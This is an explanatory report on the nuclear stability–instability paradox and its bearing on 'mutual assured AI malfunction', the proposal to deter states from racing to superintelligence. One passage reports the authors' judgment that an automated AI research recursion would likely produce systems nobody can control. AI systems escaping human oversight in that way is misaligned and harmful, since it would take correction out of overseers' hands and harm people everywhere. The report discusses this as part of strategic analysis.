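# The Stability–Instability Paradox and AI Rivalry Below the Superintelligence Threshold

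## Nuclear deterrence and the proposal to deter bids for superintelligence

The stability–instability paradox is the idea from nuclear strategy that two rivals who dare not fight an all-out war may feel freer to fight in smaller ways. Strategists developed it during the Cold War with the United States and the Soviet Union in mind, but the same reasoning could apply wherever a threat deters the worst conflict.

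AI may be such a case. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, March 2025) proposes that states can deter one another from racing to build superintelligence, meaning AI far better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Dan Hendrycks directs the research nonprofit Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang co-founded the data company Scale AI. Their proposal borrows heavily from nuclear deterrence and is hard to follow without understanding how nuclear deterrence works.

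### Deterrence and the second strike

To deter someone is to threaten to make an act cost more than it is worth, so that they decide against it. The threat works on the other side's intentions, whereas defense works on its capabilities. The same tank division can do both jobs, since it can stop an invasion and its presence can persuade a government not to order one. Glenn Snyder, an American political scientist, drew this distinction around 1960. Yamashita, in *Glenn Snyder’s Deterrence Theory and NATO’s Deterrence Strategy during the Cold War*, sets it beside a simple formula by another scholar, Alexander George, for when a threat is likely to succeed:

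p(C + R) > (1 − p)B

Here p is the probability that the defender responds, C is the cost to the attacker, R is the damage the attacker expects to suffer, and B is the benefit of a successful attack. If an attacker values the benefit at 100 and puts cost and damage together at 400, the threat works when the attacker thinks the chance of a response is better than one in five. If cost and damage total 9,900 instead, a chance of just over one in a hundred is enough. A nuclear threat can therefore work even when nobody is sure that the defender would carry it out.

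Snyder also distinguished deterrence by denial from deterrence by punishment. Denial means persuading the attacker that the attack will fail, usually because strong forces stand in the way. Punishment means threatening to retaliate for an attack, in the Cold War with nuclear weapons. Under denial, p is high because a country under invasion will almost certainly fight, but the damage is limited and the attacker can estimate it fairly well in advance. Under punishment, the damage could be enormous, but the defender may hesitate to inflict it, especially if the attacker can respond with nuclear weapons too.

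George's formula suits denial better than punishment. It assumes that the attacker gains the benefit only if the defender fails to respond. That is true if the response expels the invader, but an attacker who is punished may still keep the territory. Yamashita presents the formula only as a model, and it is best read that way.

Owning nuclear weapons does not by itself enable a state to retaliate against an attack. In the 1950s many eminent people thought it did, and repeated Robert Oppenheimer's image of two scorpions in a bottle, each able to kill the other only by losing its own life. Wohlstetter (1958), in *The Delicate Balance of Terror*, argued that this was a dangerous mistake, because an attacker who strikes first will target the weapons the victim would use to hit back. He discussed a journalist's claim that only a madman would attack the United States even if the Soviet Union had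 ten thousand missiles and the United States had only ten hydrogen bombs and ten obsolete bombers. Wohlstetter answered that if the bombers stood at ten separate bases, in very strong shelters, the odds of a given one surviving would be about one in a million.

In his account, deterrence depends on the ability to strike second. A retaliatory force must operate safely and affordably in peacetime, survive the enemy's attack, receive the order to retaliate, reach enemy territory, get past air defenses, and destroy its targets despite shelters and evacuation. The attacker can study all six requirements and pick the weakest, so the number of bombs is a poor guide to whether a balance is stable.

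Nine years later the United States had a force that could clear the hurdles. McNamara (1967), in *Mutual Deterrence*, a speech he gave as secretary of defense, listed 1,000 Minuteman missiles in underground silos, 656 missile launchers on 41 submarines, most of them hidden at sea at any time, and about 600 long-range bombers. The forces on alert alone carried more than 2,200 weapons. He estimated that 400 of these would have destroyed over a third of the Soviet population and half of Soviet industry. He called this an assured-destruction capability, meaning the power to inflict unacceptable damage "even after absorbing a surprise first strike". He said the capability had to be real and the other side had to believe it was. He contrasted it with a first-strike capability, by which he meant the power to wipe out the other side's means of retaliation. He said the Soviet Union did not have that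 power and the United States would never let it get it.

When two nuclear powers can each destroy the other even after being struck first, neither gains anything by attacking. This is called mutual assured destruction, or MAD. The strategist Donald Brennan chose the name to mock the idea. MAD depends on both populations remaining vulnerable. A working missile shield would free its owner to attack, so the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit their defenses in the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972.

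### Why a state might fear a rival's superintelligence

Most accounts of how a country could reach superintelligence quickly depend on AI speeding up AI research. People already do this research with a great deal of help from AI. Hendrycks and colleagues use the term "intelligence recursion" for a later stage, in which AI systems do all of the research and development without human researchers, and each generation designs the next. In their example, the owner of an AI that does world-class research at 100 times human speed makes 10,000 copies of it. The copies would nominally supply the labor of a million researchers, but progress would not speed up a millionfold because experiments would still need chips and time. Hendrycks and colleagues assume only a tenfold speedup, which would fit ten years of AI development into one. If the loop kept accelerating and did not soon level off, the result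 would be what the mathematician I. J. Good called an intelligence explosion.

If one country alone built superintelligence, it could put superhuman scientists and engineers to work on weapons and produce inventions faster than its rivals could answer them. Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish two degrees of advantage. A state with "subnuclear dominance" could subdue its adversaries in most contests but would still be deterred by their nuclear weapons. Even those would not deter a state with a "strategic monopoly", which might be able to find every missile submarine in the ocean or build a missile defense that works. A strategic monopoly relates to Wohlstetter's hurdles because a country whose rival can track its submarines has lost its second strike, and with it the protection of MAD.

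Promises to use a superintelligence peacefully would do little to reassure rivals. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics of the original paper, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) remark that Russia would take no comfort from such assurances by the United States.

A state would also have reason to worry if its rival failed. AI systems that design their own successors at high speed, with little human oversight, might produce something that nobody can control, and the harm would spread beyond the country responsible. Hendrycks and colleagues consider loss of control "highly likely and the default" if people start such a recursion at full speed with today's safeguards. No experiment has settled whether this judgment is right, but a government that gives it even modest weight has grounds to object to a rival's project, even if it trusts the rival. Hendrycks and Khoja expect that allies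 would be alarmed as well.

The authors fear that a government might run such a risk if it thought the alternative was losing. They cite the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" and contrast it with the Manhattan Project, whose scientists worried that the first atomic test might ignite the atmosphere. Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders, set the acceptable chance of that at three in a million. The authors suggest that officials in an AI race could come to accept a chance above ten percent.

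All of this assumes that someone can get far enough ahead. In December 2026 the American lead over China is a matter of months. Baker (2026), in *Where Does China Stand in the AI Competition?*, puts it at around six, and Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, warns that it could grow to nine. The programmer Simon Willison noted that the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 55 on a widely used index at its release, against 58 for the leading American model. The China scholar Samm Sacks, quoted in *China closes the technology gap with the US* (Chan and Castillo, 2026), calls the gap "narrow and fragile".

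In 2025 two critics of the proposal, Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, cited a gap of months as a reason to doubt that either country could gain a decisive advantage. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a short lead could be enough for whoever automates research first, because that lead would then grow. Their answer depends on how quickly AI-automated research would accelerate progress, which nobody knows. But deterrence requires only that governments take the possibility seriously. Hendrycks and Khoja note that most of the leading AI companies are planning for automated research, and they argue that a state cannot stake its security on the hope that those companies are wrong.

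### Mutual assured AI malfunction

Hendrycks and colleagues expect that a state that saw a rival making a bid for dominance, meaning an attempt to gain superintelligence or an AI lead that others could not answer, would try to wreck the project before it succeeded. They cite two nuclear precedents. Bertrand Russell, ordinarily a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union before it could grow stronger, and in the early 1960s the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear program. They argue that the expectation of such an attack would deter states from making a bid. They call the resulting standoff mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, and an attack that disables or delays a rival's AI project a maiming attack.

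The proposal is partly descriptive. The authors write that MAIM is the situation the AI powers are already in, because large AI projects are easy to disrupt and hard to protect. The datacenters that leading models require are too big and give off too much heat to hide. Building one deep underground would take three to five times as long as building an ordinary one and push the total cost into the hundreds of billions of dollars, and spies, hackers and disloyal staff could still get at it. Hendrycks and Khoja add that most AI companies have poor security, and that the supply chain for the best chips is fragile enough for a powerful state to block it for months or years.

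The paper also gives advice, and it rejects three alternatives then in circulation. It argues that letting companies do as they please would arm terrorists along with everyone else. A voluntary pause would collapse, because each side would suspect the other of carrying on in secret and no one could check. An American crash program to reach superintelligence first, which a congressional commission had recommended, would be visible from space and would invite attack, although it was meant to make such an attack irrelevant. The paper proposes deterrence in place of all three when dealing with great powers. To deal with terrorists and other actors whom threats may not restrain, it relies on controls over chips and models.

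A threat of sabotage is dangerous if nobody knows how far the sabotage would go. The paper therefore includes an example of an escalation ladder, which ranks hostile acts on five rungs from mildest to gravest. The ladder is meant to keep the victim of a limited act from mistaking it for the start of a war.

| Rung | What the attacking state does | How visible it is |
|---|---|---|
| Espionage | Finds out what a rival's AI developers are building and how far along they are | Secret, if it goes well |
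| Covert sabotage | Quietly spoils or slows a project, or steals model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) | The victim may notice a failure without learning the cause |
| Overt cyberattack | Disrupts datacenters, or the power plants that supply them, by hacking | Plain to the victim |
| Physical attack | Strikes datacenters or power plants with weapons | Plain to everyone |
| Broader hostilities | Attacks many datacenters at once, or threatens things that have nothing to do with AI | Plain to everyone |

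The escalation ladder in "Superintelligence Strategy" starts with espionage, because a state has to know what a rival is doing before it can decide whether to worry, and what it learns also guides any later action. The model for covert sabotage is Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's nuclear enrichment plant. Training a large model is unpredictable, so a developer may blame a disappointing result on bad luck. Overt cyberattacks have a more direct effect but lose that disguise. "Superintelligence Strategy" argues that physical attacks are probably unnecessary, since cyberattacks should be enough, and recommends that states improve their ability to carry out cyberattacks so that they don't need physical ones. The top rung connects to the escalation ladders that states already have for war. The lower rungs resemble what rival states already do to each other for reasons unconnected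 with superintelligence.

In this report, the superintelligence threshold is the point at which a state would treat a rival's AI project as a bid for dominance and begin escalating to stop it. Hendrycks and Khoja name one clear case, a huge fleet of AIs in a rival state that is building the next generation of AI on its own. They accept some vagueness about where the threshold lies short of that. They observe that American generals have hinted at a nuclear response to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure without saying how destructive it would have to be, and that rivals seem unwilling to test the limit. Governments could clarify their positions in talks, and if talks failed, a mild act of sabotage would signal that a project had gone too far.

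The paper draws several of its other recommendations from nuclear policy. States should build large datacenters far from cities, as they did with missile silos, so that an attack on one would kill fewer people. They should also agree not to harden their datacenters against attack, because a state that protected its project from sabotage would appear to be pursuing superintelligence. Similar reasoning led to the 1972 treaty limiting missile defense. Inspections would help everyone distinguish a dangerous project from a datacenter that only answers customers' questions, and the threat of sabotage would give states a motive to accept inspections.

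The comparison with MAD has limits, as MAIM's proponents acknowledge. MAD threatens retaliation after an attack, whereas MAIM threatens to strike a rival's project before it is finished. Hendrycks and Khoja liken this to American efforts to stop Iran from developing nuclear weapons. They argue that MAIM therefore does not need the secure second-strike forces that Wohlstetter thought essential. They also argue that it matters little whether the victim can identify the attacker, since a developer who expects sabotage from somebody has reason enough to hold back. In Snyder's terms, MAIM is closer to denial than to punishment, because a successful attack keeps the rival from getting superintelligence and, on the lower rungs of the escalation ladder, does little other harm. Critics doubt that the threat of losing a project is enough to deter a determined state. MAD has helped to prevent nuclear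 war for decades, while MAIM is meant to delay superintelligence for some years, until states can verify each other's conduct and move to a more stable arrangement.

Hendrycks and colleagues write that MAIM "does not displace MAD" and describe it as a further vulnerability that the great powers share. The United States and China would then face two threats, one against their cities and one against their most ambitious AI projects. A missile strike on a datacenter, the most extreme way to carry out the second threat, would also be an attack on the territory of a nuclear power. A government acting against a rival's AI program would therefore have strong reasons to choose much less escalatory measures, and it would have many available.

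## What the stability–instability paradox claims

In the mid-1950s, soon after the first hydrogen bombs, the British military writer B. H. Liddell Hart argued that these weapons made full-scale war less likely and, to the same extent, made limited wars and local aggression more likely. Glenn Snyder gave the argument its best-known form in a 1965 essay, "The Balance of Power and the Balance of Terror".

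The title of Snyder's essay refers to two balances. The balance of power is the old contest of armies and alliances, and the balance of terror is the nuclear standoff that was added to it after 1945. *Revisiting the ‘stability–instability paradox’ in AI-enabled warfare* (Johnson, 2024) quotes Snyder describing a view then common among strategists, that the more stable the nuclear balance is, "the lower the stability of the overall balance" at more limited levels of violence.

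A nuclear balance is stable in this sense when both sides have a secure second strike. If either side lacks one, both governments have reason to avoid even a border clash, because it may persuade one of them that nuclear war is coming and that it should launch before it loses its weapons. When both arsenals are secure, a clash is less likely to end in catastrophe, so the two governments may feel freer to fight a conventional war, or even to use a few nuclear weapons. The paradox is that measures that make all-out nuclear war less likely may make other wars more likely.

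Snyder pointed out that one could also argue the opposite. If neither side can win with a single all-out blow, a war between them is more likely to escalate in stages, and that prospect may deter both from starting one. He thought the first effect was probably the stronger one, but that fear of escalation heavily qualified it. He also saw that a conventional war could undermine nuclear stability. A state that was losing might come to think that a nuclear first strike was its least bad option, even though the nuclear balance had looked stable when the war began.

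Thomas Schelling, an economist who shaped much of nuclear strategy, and Morton Halperin had made a related point in 1961. If local wars are rare because both sides fear escalation to total war, an agreement that makes escalation less likely could make local wars more common. They added that this increase might be acceptable in exchange for greater confidence that a local war would stay local. Whether the paradox is bad news therefore depends on how many small wars one would accept to avoid a large one.

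The political scientist Robert Jervis restated the argument several times in the 1980s, beginning with his 1984 book *The Illogic of American Nuclear Strategy*. He credited Snyder with the phrase "stability-instability paradox", although Kroenig and Trager (2015), in *Nuclear Stability and Conventional Conflict*, note that Snyder described the logic without using the name. Western Europe was the case that mattered most to American strategists. The United States had promised to defend its allies with nuclear weapons if necessary, but once the Soviet Union could destroy American cities in return, the promise became hard to believe. Jervis (1991) writes in *Arms Control, Stability, and Causes of War* that when the nuclear level is very stable, a threat to answer a limited attack with an unlimited one has little credibility.

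In *The Political Effects of Nuclear Weapons* (1988), Jervis described some observers' view that nuclear weapons would prevent nuclear war but "may even facilitate" lesser violence. These observers explained Soviet involvement in Africa by arguing that the nuclear stalemate protected Moscow from a serious American response, so it could send military aid, surrogate troops and sometimes its own forces into new areas. Jervis accepted the logic of the paradox but doubted that small conflicts between nuclear powers were as safe as that logic required.

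### Two readings of the paradox

Writers who agree that nuclear stalemate encourages small conflicts often disagree about why, and Johnson separates their explanations into a red-line model and a brinkmanship model.

On the red-line reading, nuclear war would be so ruinous that neither side will let a dispute escalate to it. Both governments know this, so they treat any conflict below the nuclear line as an ordinary contest in which their possible losses are limited. As the political scientist Kenneth Waltz wrote, the impossibility of fighting at high levels makes it possible to fight at low ones. The side with stronger local forces should usually win, because each side's nuclear weapons cancel out the other's.

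The brinkmanship reading comes from Schelling. He started from the same problem as the strategists who worried about Europe, which was that a government cannot credibly threaten national suicide over a limited interest. But it can credibly do something that carries a small risk of disaster. Schelling compared this to one of two people in a rowboat starting to rock it. That person does not want to capsize and has not promised to, but the other may give in to make the rocking stop. He called such a move a threat that leaves something to chance. On this reading, a state starts a small conflict partly because it might get out of hand, and the side that will tolerate more risk has the advantage even if its forces are weaker.

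Jervis thought Schelling had described the real situation better. Nuclear powers could treat small conflicts as safe only if levels of violence were "hermetically sealed" from each other, and most leaders know they are not. His example is the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. The loss of an American U-2 spy plane over Cuba finally convinced President Kennedy that the confrontation was too dangerous to continue. A Soviet officer on the island had shot it down against Moscow's wishes, so the crisis escalated without either government deciding to escalate it.

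If the red-line reading is right, small conflicts carry almost no risk of nuclear war, and a government that starts one is relying on that. Under the brinkmanship reading, the risk never goes away, and a government uses that risk when it starts a small conflict. In that case, better communications and tighter control over weapons should help less than one would hope. Jervis compared them to better brakes on the cars in a game of chicken, which only let the drivers go faster before they frighten each other.

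Johnson defends the brinkmanship reading and calls the safety offered by a nuclear stalemate illusory. His evidence is two fictional scenarios in which AI-enabled weapons turn a crisis over Taiwan into an unintended nuclear exchange. Such scenarios can show that a path to disaster is conceivable but not how likely it is, and the choice between the two readings depends largely on that likelihood.

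A government may hold both views at once. It might begin a conflict because it believes the danger is small and later, if the conflict goes badly, use the remaining danger to frighten its rival. Jervis did not think the risk of escalation refuted the paradox. He warned that if leaders came to believe confrontations were quite safe, they would provoke more of them, and that too much stability might "make the world safe for coercion and violence".

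### A simple model

The arithmetic behind the red-line reading fits on one line. In the following model, which is only an illustration and uses invented numbers, a state provokes its rival if

g − c − eL > 0

Here g is what the state hopes to gain, c is the cost of ordinary retaliation, e is the chance that the provocation escalates to nuclear war, and L is the loss if it does.

Suppose g is 8 and c is 2, so the provocation would be worth 6 without nuclear weapons. Two rivals start with small, vulnerable arsenals. Each would lose 100 in a nuclear war, and because both fear a surprise attack, a provocation has a one-in-ten chance of causing one. The expected nuclear loss is 10, so the state holds back. Later, both build large arsenals that can survive an attack. Each would now lose 300 in a nuclear war, but neither side fears losing its weapons in a surprise attack, so the chance of escalation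 drops to one in a hundred. The expected loss is now 3, so the state goes ahead.

| Situation | e | L | eL | g − c − eL | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small, vulnerable arsenals | 0.10 | 100 | 10 | −4 | Holds back |
| Large, secure arsenals; escalation is far less likely | 0.01 | 300 | 3 | +3 | Provokes |
| Large, secure arsenals; escalation is only half as likely | 0.05 | 300 | 15 | −9 | Holds back |

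The paradox fails in the bottom row of the table. The arsenals are as secure as in the row above, and escalation is less likely than it was at the start, but the state is more cautious than ever because the possible loss has tripled. The expected loss shrinks only if the chance of escalation falls to less than a third of what it was, and this state would provoke its rival only if the chance fell below one in fifty. In general, the paradox holds only if e falls by a larger factor than L rises.

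Secure weapons do not guarantee this. They remove one cause of escalation, the fear of a disarming first strike, but accidents, misread signals and officers like the one who shot down the U-2 can still cause it. Snyder's second thought, that fear of escalation might restrain small conflicts even when the nuclear balance is stable, describes the case where e stays fairly high. No government can measure e well enough to distinguish one in a hundred from one in fifty, although that difference decides the matter here. In practice, leaders act on their beliefs about e, which can change quickly in a crisis.

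The one-line model takes e as given. Kroenig and Trager try to explain it in a draft paper that treats nuclear war as the two states' choice. In their model, the states divide a prize worth 1, and State 1 holds a share q. If State 1 fights a conventional war, it bears a cost c₁ and wins the whole prize with probability p. War therefore improves its position if p − c₁ is greater than q. If q is 0.5 and p is 0.7, for example, State 1 gains from any war that costs less than 0.2. If the cost is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1, it will want to fight one time in five.

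In their game, if either state starts a conventional war, both must immediately decide whether to launch a nuclear first strike. If State 1 can destroy most of State 2's arsenal by striking first, it will be tempted to do so. State 2 has the weaker arsenal but would rather launch its weapons than lose them, and State 1, expecting this, has even more reason to strike first. Both foresee that a conventional war would turn nuclear, so neither starts one, and the chance of conventional war drops from one in five to zero. If neither state could disarm the other, neither would have a reason to launch first, and State 1 would fight whenever the losses from war were low enough.

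The model also has a solution in which nobody ever fights, because each state expects the slightest challenge to bring a nuclear attack. Kroenig and Trager set it aside because nuclear powers have fought small conflicts. Their result supports the red-line reading, but it depends on the assumption that nuclear war starts only when somebody decides to start it. They acknowledge that the paradox sometimes reverses if nuclear war can start by chance and becomes more likely as the fighting gets worse, but they expect such cases to be exceptions.

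Schram (2025), in *Conflicts that Leave Something to Chance*, builds the element of chance into the model. In his account neither side would deliberately start a nuclear war over the asset in dispute, but any fight might turn into one by accident, and a longer fight gives accidents more time to happen. Evenly matched armies take longer to settle a war than unequal ones. The probability that a fight ends in a nuclear exchange is

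n / (n + α / (p(1 − p)))

where p is the defender's chance of winning a conventional war, n is the rate at which fights turn nuclear, and α sets how quickly they end by conventional means. If n is 0.1 and α is 1, a perfectly even fight has a 2.4 percent chance of going nuclear. A fight that one side has nine chances in ten of winning has a chance of about 0.9 percent.

A government can therefore reduce the danger by using more force, if the extra force ends the fight sooner. Schram concludes that the nuclear era should be more peaceful overall, but that its conflicts may be more aggressive and decisive. He suggests that this helps explain why the Soviet Union crushed the Hungarian uprising of 1956 so quickly and thoroughly. If he is right, conflicts under a nuclear stalemate may not always be mild, and governments might prefer one hard blow to a long series of small ones.

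### Kapur's reversal

In the Cold War version of the paradox, the feared attacker was also the stronger side on the ground. Kapur (2005), in *India and Pakistan's Unstable Peace*, argues that this matters a great deal. In 1955 the Western alliance had fewer than 25 effective divisions in Europe, while the Soviet Union had 28 to 30 in Eastern Europe and another 60 to 70 in its own western territory. Later analysts questioned how large the Soviet advantage was, but Western governments at the time believed that the Soviet Union could win a conventional war. Such a war would therefore look more attractive to Moscow if it was less likely to turn nuclear.

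The United States responded by trying to make escalation more likely. It stationed troops in Europe partly as a trip wire, so that any invasion would involve American forces at once. It placed tactical nuclear weapons where an invading army would overrun them unless their crews fired them first. It also drew up plans for limited nuclear strikes, which a president might be more willing to order than an all-out attack. In terms of the simple model, these measures were meant to keep e from falling too far. Kapur adds that the absence of a Soviet invasion does not disprove the paradox, since these measures may have prevented one.

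In South Asia the positions are reversed. Pakistan wants to change the border in Kashmir, and it is the weaker side. When Kapur wrote, India had nearly twice as many active troops, about twice as many combat aircraft, and 1.7 times as many tanks. Pakistan might do well for the first few weeks of a war, but India could bring up its reserves and win a long one. If both sides were sure that a war would stay conventional, India could answer any Pakistani attack with an overwhelming one of its own, so Pakistan would have good reason not to attack.

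Kapur therefore argues that nuclear danger, rather than nuclear safety, encouraged Pakistan to support insurgents in Kashmir and to seize territory at Kargil in 1999. A limited attack must be unlikely to cause a nuclear war immediately, or Pakistan would not dare to make it. But a full-scale war must be likely enough to turn nuclear that India hesitates to start one in reply. The danger also alarms other countries, and Pakistani leaders hoped that outsiders would settle the Kashmir dispute on better terms than Pakistan could get by itself.

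The simple model can accommodate this if c depends on how much the rival fears a nuclear war. Suppose again that a limited attack would gain Pakistan 8, with a one-in-a-hundred chance of a nuclear loss of 300. While India fears that a full-scale war would turn nuclear, it keeps its retaliation small. With c at 2, the attack is worth +3 to Pakistan. If nuclear war became impossible, the expected nuclear loss would disappear, but India would be free to retaliate with full force. If that raised c to 12, the attack would be worth −4, so removing the nuclear danger would protect India from attack.

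Kapur's disagreement with other scholars is partly about the meaning of "strategic stability". He defines it as a low likelihood that a conventional war will turn nuclear, while Kroenig and Trager define it as the absence of a first-strike advantage. Two states that could not disarm each other, but might still use nuclear weapons late in a losing war, would be stable by Kroenig and Trager's definition but not by Kapur's. *Revisiting Strategic Stability*, a chapter from Japan's National Institute for Defense Studies, says a common understanding of the term is "notoriously lacking".

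The rest of the disagreement is real and matters for policy. Under the usual form of the paradox, efforts to make nuclear war less likely in South Asia could lead to more fighting in Kashmir. If Kapur is right, they should lead to less, although India would respond more forcefully to any attack that did occur. His argument is close to the brinkmanship reading, except that the nuclear danger serves mainly to deter retaliation. It gets some support from Schram's model, in which greater nuclear risk can make a defender less willing to fight and so cause deterrence to fail more often.

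### What the paradox needs

These arguments suggest four conditions for the usual form of the paradox, in which stability at the top makes lesser conflict more likely.

1. Both sides must believe the top-level threat. If one side thinks that it could win an all-out war, or that its rival would never retaliate, then it has no need to keep its attacks small.
2. Both sides must recognize a firebreak, meaning a gap between kinds of conflict that they hesitate to cross. Otherwise any small attack may look like the start of a large one, and e stays high.
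3. At least one side must want something that it does not have. Kroenig and Trager's State 1 never starts a war if it already holds as large a share as it could expect to win. A nuclear stalemate between Britain and France leads to no border clashes because neither wants the other's territory.
4. The dissatisfied side must have some means of getting what it wants without crossing the firebreak, and it must expect to survive the ordinary retaliation. This is the condition that Kapur finds missing in South Asia, where a purely conventional war would favor India.

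In forestry, a firebreak is a strip of cleared land that stops a fire from spreading. Nuclear strategists used the term mainly for the gap between conventional and nuclear weapons. A very small nuclear weapon might kill fewer people than a night of conventional bombing, but anyone can tell whether a bomb was nuclear, and a rule against all nuclear weapons is easier to keep than a rule against large ones. Schelling argued that rivals who cannot negotiate tend to settle on limits that stand out in this way, such as a river, a border, or the complete absence of a certain weapon.

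Other limits can supplement the nuclear one. The political scientist Šumit Ganguly, whom Kapur quotes, wrote that nuclear weapons create incentives for small wars in peripheral areas so long as neither side breaches "certain shared thresholds". It matters that the thresholds are shared, because if one government thinks the line runs along a border and the other thinks it runs around a particular city, each may believe it is showing restraint while the other sees it escalating.

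A firebreak also depends on what governments do to maintain it, and they do not always want it to be clear. A clear firebreak makes a small conflict less likely to become a catastrophe, but it also helps a state that plans small attacks, because that state can stay just short of the line. A state that expects to suffer such attacks may therefore prefer to blur it. American strategists in the Cold War spoke of "coupling" a conventional war in Europe to a global nuclear one, and of a "seamless web of deterrence" between the two. Kroenig and Trager point out that this amounted to deliberately destabilizing the nuclear balance, although its advocates avoided that word.

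### The security dilemma and salami tactics

Two other ideas from strategy are easy to confuse with the paradox because they can explain some of the same behavior.

The security dilemma arises when a state's steps to protect itself make other states less safe. One country builds missiles because it is afraid, and its neighbor becomes afraid too and builds its own. Jervis, in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978), stressed that this can trap even states that are satisfied with the status quo. No higher authority can guarantee that the others will stay peaceful, so each must prepare in case they don't. The stability–instability paradox, by contrast, requires a state that is dissatisfied with the status quo and confident enough to act when it sees a chance to change it.

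The security dilemma and the stability–instability paradox also call for different remedies. In a security dilemma, a state should make both sides safer by convincing its rival that it will not attack. If the paradox is at work, convincing a rival that war will not escalate may encourage the rival to cause trouble. Evidence to distinguish the two is often hard to get, because a government that has increased its spying or moved troops to a border will usually call its motive defensive, whatever it really is.

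Salami tactics involve taking something large in slices, each too small to be worth fighting over. Schelling joked that a child must have invented them. A child who is told not to go in the water will sit on the bank with his feet in it, then stand up, then wade a little deeper, until his parent wonders what happened to the rule. The tactic works against any commitment whose limits are vague. It doesn't require nuclear weapons, and it can succeed when only one side is making threats.

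The paradox is a claim about how often states will come into conflict, not about whether their actions add up to a larger plan. A state might respond to nuclear stalemate with a single raid, or with the kind of short, overwhelming campaign that Schram describes, and neither would be salami tactics. When a state does use salami tactics during a stalemate, each slice is safer to take because the victim's most powerful threat is too extreme to use against any single one.

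A conflict between nuclear rivals is an instance of the paradox only if they would have fought less had the nuclear balance between them been less stable. Some rivals would have fought just as much, since states often acquire nuclear weapons because they already have dangerous enemies. Others might have fought a small war because nuclear weapons made the large war they would otherwise have fought too dangerous. In that case, the nuclear stalemate would have made small wars more common but the world less violent.

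## What happened beneath the nuclear stalemate

No two nuclear-armed states have fought an all-out war with each other, but some have fought smaller wars, armed each other's enemies and shot down each other's planes. It is hard to say how much of this conflict nuclear deterrence caused and how much it merely failed to prevent, because there is no Cold War without nuclear weapons to compare it with.

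### Proxy wars of the Cold War

The Korean War began in June 1950, when North Korea invaded the South with Stalin's approval, and ended with an armistice in July 1953. It killed about 36,500 Americans and perhaps two to three million people in all. The war came rather early to be an example of the paradox, because the Soviet Union had tested its first atomic bomb only ten months before the invasion. It had a handful of bombs, against about 300 in the American arsenal, and no reliable way to deliver them to the United States. The bomb may still have influenced Stalin's decision. According to a Soviet summary of his talks with the North Korean leader Kim Il Sung that spring, Stalin thought it made the Americans less likely to intervene. But he also cited the communist victory in China and signs that Washington had little interest in Korea.

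The Americans did intervene, and China entered the war that autumn. Both sides observed limits. American pilots destroyed most of North Korea's cities but had orders not to bomb the Chinese air bases across the Yalu River. President Truman dismissed his commander, Douglas MacArthur, who wanted to take the war into China. China described its army in Korea as volunteers.

American combat troops fought in Vietnam from 1965 to 1973, and about 58,000 Americans died. Estimates of Vietnamese deaths range from one million to more than three million. The Soviet Union gave North Vietnam anti-aircraft missiles, which Soviet crews fired at first. China sent some 320,000 engineers and anti-aircraft troops over several years. The United States bombed the North but did not invade it, largely because it feared that the Chinese army would intervene as it had in Korea. China had tested its first nuclear weapon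 only in 1964, so its army did more to deter an invasion than its nuclear weapons did.

Soviet troops occupied Afghanistan from December 1979 to February 1989. About 15,000 of them died, along with perhaps a million Afghans. The United States armed the resistance through Pakistan. Soviet forces raided across the border but never invaded Pakistan to cut off the supplies.

Nuclear deterrence helps explain why Washington and Moscow fought through other people's armies in these wars. It explains less well why the wars happened. Korea and Vietnam were divided countries whose governments each wanted the whole, and Moscow went into Afghanistan to save a failing communist government. Even without nuclear weapons, the United States would have been very unlikely to send an army to stop the Soviets there. Great powers also used proxies before 1945, as when Germany, Italy and the Soviet Union sent men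 and weapons to the Spanish Civil War.

### The secret air war over Korea

From November 1950, Soviet pilots flew jet fighters against American aircraft over North Korea. They used Chinese or North Korean markings and stayed away from the front line and the open sea, where the Americans might have captured a downed pilot. Arbitter (2020), in *Book Review*, recounts that interviews with former pilots and access to Soviet archives in the early 1990s revealed that the two superpowers had fought in the air for two years. Declassified American documents later showed that American officials had known about the Soviet pilots and had helped to keep them secret.

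In *Secret Wars*, Carson explains covert intervention as a way to prevent a larger war. When a government intervenes openly, its rival's public and more hawkish politicians will demand a response. If the intervention stays secret, the rival's leaders can ignore it without appearing weak. They can also infer something about the government's intentions from the secrecy, because a government that wanted a wider war would have less reason to hide its part in a small one. Other major powers almost always detect such interventions, so the secrecy mainly keeps the public from finding out. A rival government that also wants to avoid a larger war may keep the secret too.

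This account would explain why Washington kept quiet about the Soviet pilots. If Americans had learned that Russians were killing American airmen, many would have wanted to attack the bases in China or the Soviet Union itself. Similarly, Preble notes in an essay on Carson's book that the Reagan administration kept concealing some of its activities in the Afghan war to stop it from escalating.

Carson traces the practice back to the First World War, so nuclear weapons did not create it. It requires only that governments fear a larger war more than they want to win the present one. The practice still makes the paradox more plausible, because it lets rivals hurt each other while limiting the danger of a larger war. But it works only as long as both governments can keep the secret and want to.

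Secrecy also complicates the historical record. The Stimson Center's *Four Days in May* (2025) lists only three cases of serious, deadly fighting directly between two nuclear states: the Sino-Soviet clashes of 1969, Kargil in 1999 and the India–Pakistan conflict of 2025. It omits the air war over Korea, although that war lasted longer than the other three combined. Governments may have hidden other cases more successfully.

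### The Sino-Soviet border in 1969

China and the Soviet Union both claimed Zhenbao, a small uninhabited island in the Ussuri River. On March 2, 1969, Chinese soldiers ambushed a Soviet patrol there and killed 31 men. In a larger fight on March 15, the Soviets used tanks and rocket artillery. Nearly 60 Soviet soldiers died at the island. Chinese accounts put China's losses at a few dozen, while Soviet estimates ran into the hundreds. In August, Soviet forces killed about 30 Chinese soldiers at the other end of the border, in Xinjiang.

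Neither side tried to take much territory or used its air force for major attacks. But Moscow began to hint at escalation, and in August a Soviet diplomat asked an American official how the United States would react to a Soviet attack on China's nuclear facilities. Chinese leaders took the danger seriously enough to leave Beijing that October, even though they had already agreed to talks.

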